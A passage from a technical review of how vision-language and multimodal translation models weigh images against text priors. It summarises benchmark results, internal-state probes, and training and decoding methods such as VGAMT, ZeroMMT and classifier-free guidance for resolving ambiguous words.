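| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.9% | 39.3% | 5.8% |

The last two columns are stronger evidence of text habits than any accuracy score. If each question's three wrong options were equally plausible, errors unrelated to the earlier answer would repeat it about a third of the time. For all four models, at least 87% of errors repeat the earlier answer. The options surely aren't equally plausible, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

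The rates can't be read as error rates for ordinary pictures, since the researchers chose scenes that contradict common expectations. It is like testing a translator of "glasses" only on photographs of tumblers when nearly all the training photographs showed spectacles. The habit also varied with the subject. GPT-5.5 repeated its answer for 35% of questions about science and mathematics and 12% of those about physical properties. (Its six category rates average only 19%, which is hard to square with the overall 26%, so the order of the categories is safer to rely on than the exact figures.)

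Larger models resist their priors better in most of Ma and colleagues' results, although the paper concludes that they do not. In the InternVL3.5 family, the rate falls from 51.5% at 2 billion parameters to 30.0% at 38 billion. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, it falls from 63.2% at 3 billion to 37.0% at 72 billion. The only exception is InternVL3, whose models with 38 and 78 billion parameters both score about 37%. Results from small open models therefore probably overstate the problem in larger ones.

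For open models, the researchers could also measure changes in probability that don't alter the answer. They divided the odds of the correct answer with the picture by the odds without it, then averaged the logarithm of this ratio. For Qwen3.5-27B the average was 8.64, so a typical picture multiplied the odds of the correct answer by more than 5,000. Yet the model repeated its wrong answer 39% of the time. Larger models had more questions on which the picture had a very strong effect but no fewer on which it had hardly any, a difference that averages like this don't show.

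When the prompt told Qwen3-VL-8B to think step by step, the model relied more on text habits, with its prior adherence rising from 42.7% to 47.7%. The main comparison reports this result for no other model. Only the prompt changed in this test, whereas the models in the *VIDA* experiment had trained on reasoning that returns to the image. Written reasoning adds text for the model to continue from, and it seems to help only when that text keeps referring to what the image shows.

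### Closed models and translation

ViSiP-Bench shows that leading closed models have text habits, but it tested them on questions about odd pictures, not on translation, and the companies have released newer models since. *ImgMT* tested translation of text inside diagrams and maps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 62.3 chrF both with and without the image, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 57.9 with it and 58.0 without. But about 60% of the labels were proper names, which seldom need a picture, so these results can't show whether the two models would use an image when they needed it. *ImgMT* also cites a 2026 study by Guerra and Khrapunova, in which relevant images helped on CoMMuTE but not consistently on technical documents.

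Some evidence suggests that closed models use images to translate. In Fantinuoli's interpreting test, GPT-4o translated ambiguous words more accurately with an image, though the test had only 40 such items and the model is now old.

*LaViSA* (2026) tests newer models on a related skill, understanding sentences with ambiguous structure. It pairs 700 such sentences with a generated image for each possible reading. On the harder of its two accuracy measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 67.1%. Human annotators matched more than 90% of the images to the intended reading, so unclear images explain only part of the shortfall. But as with *VIDA*, a wrong answer may reflect poor vision, a poor grasp of the sentence, or a preference for the more likely reading.

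### Where the image takes effect in the network

Researchers can also look for language priors inside open models. Long and colleagues found a point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B where the internal vectors with and without the image begin to move apart, and they found the same transition in all ten models they tested. In Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, it happened about 60% of the way through the network.

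The size of the difference after that point predicts correct answers better than attention to the image does. On a visual reasoning benchmark, the difference had a rank correlation of 0.72 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers, compared with 0.09 for the model's average attention to the image.

Measuring a model's internal states does not always predict correctness much better than comparing its outputs. For InternVL3-8B on another benchmark, the internal measure had a correlation of 0.57 with correctness, while comparing the model's output probabilities with and without the image gave 0.56. In Gemma-3-4B, even the layers before the transition had a correlation of 0.47, so the early layers are not always as uninformative as they are in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, so it cannot be used on closed models.

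A small difference after the transition shows that the image had little influence on the answer, but not whether the network failed to recognise what was in the image or recognised it and gave it too little weight.

### Seeing the evidence and weighing it

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tried to separate these two faults by asking models about the evidence before asking for the answer. Their task is to fill a gap in a caption, as in the source-masking experiments. One caption reads "Some women are playing ___ on the beach", and the picture shows women playing football and men playing volleyball. A model that relies on the text writes "volleyball". The researchers checked three things with yes-or-no questions:

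1. Does the model find the right object or activity? (Is football being played?)
2. Does it connect it with the right people? (Are the women playing football, and the men volleyball?)
3. Does it reject the tempting alternative? (Are the women playing volleyball, or the men football?)

They then compared captions where a model kept its wrong text-only word after seeing the picture with captions where it corrected the word. Gemma 3 4B passed the first check on 93% of the captions where it kept the wrong word and 99% of those where it made the correction. It passed the third check on 16% and 60%, respectively. The other three models in this comparison showed the same pattern, with average gaps of about 10 points on each of the first two checks and 34 on the third.

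The high scores on the first two checks are weak evidence that the models recognized what was happening in the picture, because the correct answer to every question in those checks is yes. In the third check, the correct answer is always no, so a model that always answered yes would pass the first two checks and fail the third without using the picture. The failures on the third check may therefore mean that the models didn't recognize the football, rather than that they recognized it and failed to use that information. Asking the first question about a sport that isn't in the picture would show how much of the score comes from a tendency to answer yes.

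The captions for which a model passed all three checks are better evidence of how it weighs the image against the text. Five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters still filled the gap wrongly in about 2–10% of these cases. All five did slightly worse when the text made the wrong word at least 99 times as likely as the right one. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 89.9%. No single model's difference is convincing, because the samples are small, some with fewer than 60 captions.

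Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the text's influence while keeping the same visual details, for example by changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". This could change the word the model chose even though its answers to the checks stayed the same. The researchers selected these examples to show that such cases exist, not to measure how common they are. Still, if a model answers correctly about the picture but its completion changes with the caption's phrasing, it has probably detected the visual evidence and weighted it poorly.

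The same fault is easier to isolate in an experiment from *Prior Directions* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It asked four open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to locate items on a computer screen, then repeated the question with a sentence that gave an outdated location. Depending on the model and the wording, the outdated sentence turned 4–34% of all the test questions from right to wrong, compared with 1.5–4% for an irrelevant sentence. The models had first answered these questions correctly from the same screenshot, so they could see the item. Between 69% and 99% of the new errors gave the outdated location.

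The researchers then edited the models' internal states to remove part of the change that the outdated sentence had caused, which restored the right answer in 60 of 66 cases. The information from the screen was evidently still available to the network. However, the misleading text was in the prompt, whereas a translator's habit of writing *lunettes* comes from training, so the same kind of edit may not work on it.

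## Training and decoding methods that make the image count

A model trained on complete captions gains little from using the image, while one trained on captions with blanks may use it only when a word is missing. VGAMT is trained on both kinds of caption. Its score of 67.1% in French on CoMMuTE's ambiguous sentences suggests that training with blanks can also help a model use the image for words like "glasses", where nothing in the text shows that the image is needed.

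### Blanks as a second task

Futeral and colleagues began with mBART, a text-only translation model they had fine-tuned on millions of sentence pairs. They froze its weights and added adapters, small trainable layers between the existing ones. They trained the adapters on two tasks, choosing one at random for each batch of training examples.

The first task was to translate Multi30K captions, using their photographs as additional input. The second used about 2 million English captions from Conceptual Captions. The network received each photograph and its caption with 25% of the tokens blanked out, and had to predict the missing words. The translation task used complete sentences, unlike the word-dropout experiments on AmbigCaps.

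Two kinds of image vector join the words in the encoder. One comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and represents the whole picture. The others come from MDETR, which finds the regions that the words of a caption refer to. VGAMT uses these links to restrict attention. The weight that position i gives to position j is

a_ij = c_ij · exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l c_il · exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

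Here q_i and k_j are vectors that the network computes for the two positions, and d is their dimension. Without the c terms, this is ordinary attention. The term c_ij is 1 if both positions are words, if both are regions, or if MDETR has linked the word to the region, and 0 otherwise. In "He put his glasses on the table", "glasses" can attend to the region that shows them, while "put" attends to no region. The network therefore doesn't have to learn to discount irrelevant regions. Every word can still attend to the CLIP vector.

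The table shows what happened in French when the researchers removed or changed one part at a time.

| Version | CoMMuTE accuracy | BLEU, Multi30K 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete VGAMT | 67.1% | 67.2 |
| Ordinary attention | 64.6% | 67.0 |
| Blanks first, then translation | 63.3% | 66.2 |
| No region vectors | 63.0% | 66.7 |
| All weights trainable, no adapters | 60.5% | 66.9 |
| No task with blanks | 52.0% | 67.7 |
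| No CLIP vector | 50.3% | 66.4 |

The version without blanks has the best BLEU score and is close to chance on CoMMuTE. It also wasn't trained on the 2 million extra photographs, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the blanks from that of the extra photographs. The restricted attention matters much less, and its advantage of 2.5 points is uncertain because the standard error for the version with ordinary attention is 1.6. Accuracy peaked at 25% blanks and fell steadily above that.

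VGAMT's gain reflects correct use of the image, because a model that responded to the image at random would still score 50% on CoMMuTE. The gain was smaller in German (59.0% accuracy) and Czech (55.6%).

VGAMT translated ordinary captions nearly as well as its text-only counterpart. It matched the counterpart in French, scored 0.3 to 0.6 BLEU points lower in German, and in Czech scored one point lower on one test set and 0.3 higher on the other. When it generated its own French translations of the CoMMuTE sentences, COMET rose from 0.306 to 0.362 (on an older scale), but BLEU fell from 34.5 to 32.2. It correctly translated "bow" as *noeud* for the ribbon and *arc* for the archer's weapon, while the text-only system got both wrong.

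### Learning without translated captions

VGAMT still needs human-translated captions, which are expensive. The German translations for Multi30K cost €23,000. ZeroMMT, which Futeral and colleagues introduced in *Towards Zero-Shot Multimodal Machine Translation*, needs only English captions with images. It starts from NLLB, a text-only translation model, which it also uses to translate 2.8 million captions into six languages. NLLB's weights stay frozen, while adapters learn to use a single image vector from SigLIP.

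Training combines two losses. The first is the masked-word loss:

L_mask = −Σ_j log p_new(y_j | y₁ … y_j₋₁, x_masked, v)

In this formula, x_masked is the English caption with 25% of its tokens blanked out, v is the image, and y is the target text, which the paper defines as the machine translation of the caption. A network can lower this loss by using the image to recover the information missing from the caption.

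The second loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new system's probabilities have moved from those of the original translator. Here the caption is complete:

L_KL = Σ_j Σ_w p_old(w | y₁ … y_j₋₁, x) · log [p_old(w | y₁ … y_j₋₁, x) / p_new(w | y₁ … y_j₋₁, x, v)]

The inner sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. The total loss is L_mask + 0.1 · L_KL.

The second loss preserves the translator's skill, but also its language prior. Suppose that NLLB gives *lunettes* a probability of 0.9 and *verres* 0.1. If a photograph of tumblers leads the new system to reverse these probabilities, the divergence is 0.9 · log₂ 9 − 0.1 · log₂ 9 ≈ 2.5 bits, and training penalises the system by a tenth of that even though it chose the right word. The small weight limits this penalty. When the researchers raised the weight too far, CoMMuTE accuracy dropped sharply.

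Training on the machine translations in the usual way would be worse in this respect, because if NLLB had written *lunettes*, the loss would be lowest when the new system gave that word a probability of 1, which is higher than the probability NLLB gave it. When the usual method was used instead, the smallest model's average CoMMuTE accuracy fell from 56.9% to 55.5%, and BLEU on ordinary sentences also fell slightly.

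Accuracy rose with the size of the underlying translator. The BLEU scores below are averages over ten test sets made up mostly of sentences that can be translated without the image.

| Size of NLLB (parameters) | CoMMuTE, French | CoMMuTE, average of six languages | BLEU, NLLB alone | BLEU, ZeroMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 58.7% | 56.9% | 33.2 | 32.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 62.2% | 59.5% | 36.0 | 35.6 |
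| 3.3 billion | 65.0% | 61.6% | 38.1 | 37.6 |

The researchers also retrained a VGAMT-like system on the 600-million-parameter NLLB with the same kind of image vector. It scored 61.3% in French, 57.1% in German and 57.5% in Czech, 1.4 to 2.6 points above ZeroMMT, so human translations help, but less than one might expect.

ZeroMMT also helps to show what masking words contributes. Without the masked-word loss, the 600-million-parameter model was trained on the same captions and photographs but reached only 50.3% accuracy. Exposure to images was not enough, because the remaining loss, a divergence penalty, trained the model to match a translator that had never seen them. When the divergence penalty was removed instead, accuracy rose to 58.9% but BLEU collapsed to 14.1.

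The training task also mattered more than the image-recognition network. ZeroMMT still averaged 55.5% with vectors from ResNet-50, the network used in the closed-gate results described earlier.

In a blind comparison, people who could see the images judged French translations from NLLB and the largest ZeroMMT model. They clearly preferred ZeroMMT on 100 ambiguous sentences. On 100 Multi30K captions, they rated 80 pairs equal, preferred NLLB in 11 and preferred ZeroMMT in 9. A few of ZeroMMT's losses came from hallucinations, which the researchers attribute to the model receiving an image it didn't need.

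### Amplifying the image while decoding

ZeroMMT's remaining weakness resembles VGAMT's: the image often moves the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, can exaggerate that movement without further training. For each possible next word w, the system calculates one probability from the original text-only translator and one from the multimodal system, and combines them:

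p_guided(w) = p_text(w) + γ · [p_image(w) − p_text(w)]

Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary multimodal system, and a larger γ amplifies the difference the image makes. Suppose a photograph of tumblers raises the probability of *verres* from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers that of *lunettes* from 0.9 to 0.6. With γ = 1, the system still writes *lunettes*. With γ = 1.5, *verres* gets 0.1 + 1.5 · 0.3 = 0.55 and *lunettes* gets 0.9 − 1.5 · 0.3 = 0.45, so the system correctly writes *verres*.

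Futeral and colleagues measured the trade-off for the largest ZeroMMT, averaging over languages and test sets:

| γ | CoMMuTE accuracy | BLEU, ordinary sentences | COMET, ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 61.6% | 37.6 | 81.1 |
| 1.25 | 64.2% | 37.3 | 81.0 |
| 1.5 | 65.8% | 36.8 | 80.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.5% | 35.0 | 79.9 |
| 2.5 | 70.3% | 32.2 | 78.4 |
| 3.0 | 71.7% | 28.8 | 76.3 |

The first increases in γ improve accuracy with little loss in BLEU. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 adds 4.2 points of accuracy and lowers BLEU by 0.8, whereas raising it from 2.5 to 3 adds 1.4 points and lowers BLEU by 3.4. Using a larger translator works better than strong guidance, because the 600-million-parameter model reaches 65.4% accuracy only at γ = 3, where its BLEU score is just 25.0.

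The rise in accuracy means that guidance mostly amplifies useful evidence, at least when the image clearly shows one of the meanings. But it also amplifies mistakes. If an irrelevant photograph lowers the probability of *lunettes* from 0.9 to 0.7, a γ of 3 lowers it to 0.3 and the system writes *verres*. Small shifts like this could explain why guidance worsens translations of ordinary sentences, although Futeral and colleagues didn't test it with unrelated images. Guidance also can't help a network that ignores its images, because the difference it multiplies is then zero. It requires both sets of probabilities for every word, which adds computation.

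### Choosing which words to hide

If a blank replaces "of" or "the", a network can fill it from the surrounding words without learning anything about the photograph. Several researchers have therefore tried to choose the blanks more carefully.

In *Choosing What to Mask*, Sato, Caseli and Specia (2023) used Portuguese–English subtitles from instructional videos. They first trained a network to restore hidden words and image regions, and then trained it to translate. They kept the share of hidden items at 15% but hid more gendered pronouns and regions showing people.

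| Hidden items | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.80 | 78.04 |
| One third of hidden regions show people | 52.70 | 79.63 |
| Two thirds of hidden regions show people | 51.65 | 78.64 |
| One third of hidden words are pronouns | 52.64 | 79.45 |
| Two thirds of hidden words are pronouns | 52.21 | 79.27 |

The gains shrink at higher shares, and Sato and colleagues suggest this is because the network is then trained less on everything else. In their examples, the new systems produce "she" or "her" for a person where the old one produced "it".

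These results are weak evidence that the network uses the image better. During the first stage it receives the sentence in both languages, so it can often restore a hidden "she" from the Portuguese *ela* beside it. VTLM + MMT, a system trained this way with random blanks, scored at chance on CoMMuTE. The pronouns could also have improved because the network reads the text better. One example is more suggestive. The Portuguese *seu cabelo* can mean "your hair" or "her hair", and only the new system chose "her". Swapping the video frames would show whether that choice depended on the image.

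In *Detecting Concrete Visual Tokens for Multimodal Machine Translation*, Bowen, Vijayan and colleagues (2024) instead hid words for things that a picture can show. They found these words with language-processing tools, an object detector, or a combination that checks one against the other. They report better translation and better use of visual context than their baseline. Futeral and colleagues describe both approaches as slightly better than hiding words at random.

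### Rewarding information from the image

Another approach leaves the sentence intact and adds a reward for depending on the image. Ji and colleagues start from the information that an image V shares with a sentence X and its translation Y, and split it into two parts:

I(X, Y; V) = I(X; V) + I(Y; V | X)

To increase the first part, they train the text encoder to give a caption a vector closer to that of its own photograph than other captions' vectors are. The second part is what the image adds about the translation once the sentence is known. To increase it, they make a damaged copy ṽ of the image vector by setting a random selection of its numbers to zero, and add the loss

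max{0, m − log [p(y | x, v) / p(y | x, ṽ)]}

The loss is zero once the reference translation is more likely with the intact vector than with the damaged one by a margin m. If m is one bit, the translation must be twice as likely with the intact vector.

A network can satisfy this by making the reference more likely with the intact image, which improves translation, or by making it less likely with the damaged one, which does not. Results on AmbigCaps suggest that the network relied considerably on the second method. The third column below gives the score with matching images minus the reported drop in score when the images are wrong or blank.

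| Training of the gated-fusion network | BLEU, matching images | BLEU, wrong or blank images | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 38.06 | 34.74 | 79.7% |
| With the first reward | 38.72 | 35.37 | 80.2% |
| With the second reward | 38.74 | 34.37 | 79.9% |
| With both | 39.40 | 31.09 | 80.7% |

Using both rewards widened the score gap between matching and wrong images by 5.0 points. Better translation with the right image accounted for 1.3 of those points, and worse translation with a wrong or missing image accounted for the other 3.7. Gender accuracy rose by 0.9 points, which is at most nine captions in a test set of 1,000. A text-only network scored 37.60 BLEU, so users with unreliable images would be better off using that.

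Ji and colleagues got the best results when they set at least half of the numbers in the image vector to zero, but not all of them. When they set the whole vector to zero, the network could detect the empty vector without learning to use a real one, which is another shortcut.

The reward also can't supply information that the training data lack. Multi30K's German translators hadn't seen the photographs, so the data contained little that the second reward could use. The method still raised BLEU on the 2017 German test set from 33.59 to 34.58. Regularisation is a plausible cause of the gain, given the noise experiments.

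Training objectives that involve images can raise translation scores without making the model use the images. Hirasawa, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Prediction Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Modal Machine Translation*, trained a network both to translate and to predict image vectors from the sentence. It averaged 46.1 BLEU on English–French, compared with 44.9 for a text-only network trained on the same languages. But shuffling the photographs changed its METEOR score by only 0.03 points on complete captions, and it scored 50.9% on CoMMuTE.

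*Imagination and Contemplation* (2025) combines a divergence penalty like ZeroMMT's with a reward for final translations that match the image. The paper reports its clearest gains on visually ambiguous or loosely matching content.

### Reasoning about the ambiguous words

Vision-language models can also follow instructions about when to use the image. *Detect, Disambiguate, and Translate* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DeDiT, in which the model first lists any words whose translation the sentence leaves ambiguous. If there are any, it explains what the image shows about them before translating. Otherwise, it translates immediately.

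They tested this by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The table gives averages over French, German and Czech on Multi30K.

| Input and prompt | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 41.73 | 87.29 |
| Text and image, ordinary prompt | 39.20 | 86.85 |
| Text and image, DeDiT prompt | 42.69 | 87.52 |

(The paper prints 85.86 as the middle COMET average, but its figures for the three languages average 86.85.)

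With an ordinary prompt, adding the image lowered BLEU by 2.5 points. DeDiT eliminated this drop and scored one BLEU point higher than text alone, though not in French. So few sentences in Multi30K depend on the image that it is unclear from the gain whether the model resolved more ambiguities.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-7B, a small open model, and tested it on CoMMuTE. They gave Claude the Multi30K captions, images and human translations, and had it write the reasoning that connects them. LLaVA-7B averaged 64.1% without fine-tuning, 63.8% when fine-tuned on the translations alone, and 67.8% when fine-tuned with the written reasoning. They counted an answer as correct if the model's own translation was more similar to the right reference than to the wrong one, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of VGAMT or ZeroMMT. As in the original test, a system that ignores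 the image scores 50%.

The four-point gain is evidence of better use of the image, but COMET on the same sentences was lower with reasoning (86.2) than with ordinary fine-tuning (88.0). Most of the loss was in Czech, and nearly all the rest was in French. The training data also have a weakness, because Claude was given the human translation before it explained the choice. When a German translator had guessed wrongly without the photograph, Claude had to justify a word that did not match the photograph, unless filtering removed the example.

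DeDiT reasons about the image only on demand, but the model receives the image every time. Wang and colleagues point out that this saves no image processing. It also lets the image influence the translation of a sentence that the model has classified as unambiguous. Their router avoids both problems by withholding the image.

### Unrelated and misleading images

Having the right images matters more when a method makes a system rely on them more. Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova (2026), in *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, measured how current models behave without any of these methods. Six vision-language models translated CoMMuTE sentences into five languages with no image, the right image, a random image, and the image showing the sentence's other meaning.

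The right image raised chrF by 2.1 to 5.8 points. A random image changed it by less than about one point for four of the models, but lowered it by 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 9.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's losses didn't come from choosing the wrong meaning more often, so the random images must have disturbed the rest of the translation. These results come from single runs, and the researchers warn against reading much into differences of two points or less.

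Every model scored lower when given an image of the ambiguous word's other meaning, roughly in proportion to its gain from the right image. This is expected because a grounded system translates according to the image even when someone has attached the wrong one. Guidance with a high γ should make these mistranslations more likely.

Protecting against unsuitable images therefore requires checking the image, and the methods above offer little protection. VGAMT's restricted attention should block regions that match no word, but every word still attends to the CLIP vector. The router from Wang and colleagues takes only the sentence as input, so it can't detect an unsuitable picture. Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova suggest matching images to texts automatically before translation. That could catch a random photograph, but a picture of tumblers fits "He put his glasses on the table" as well as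 a picture of spectacles does.
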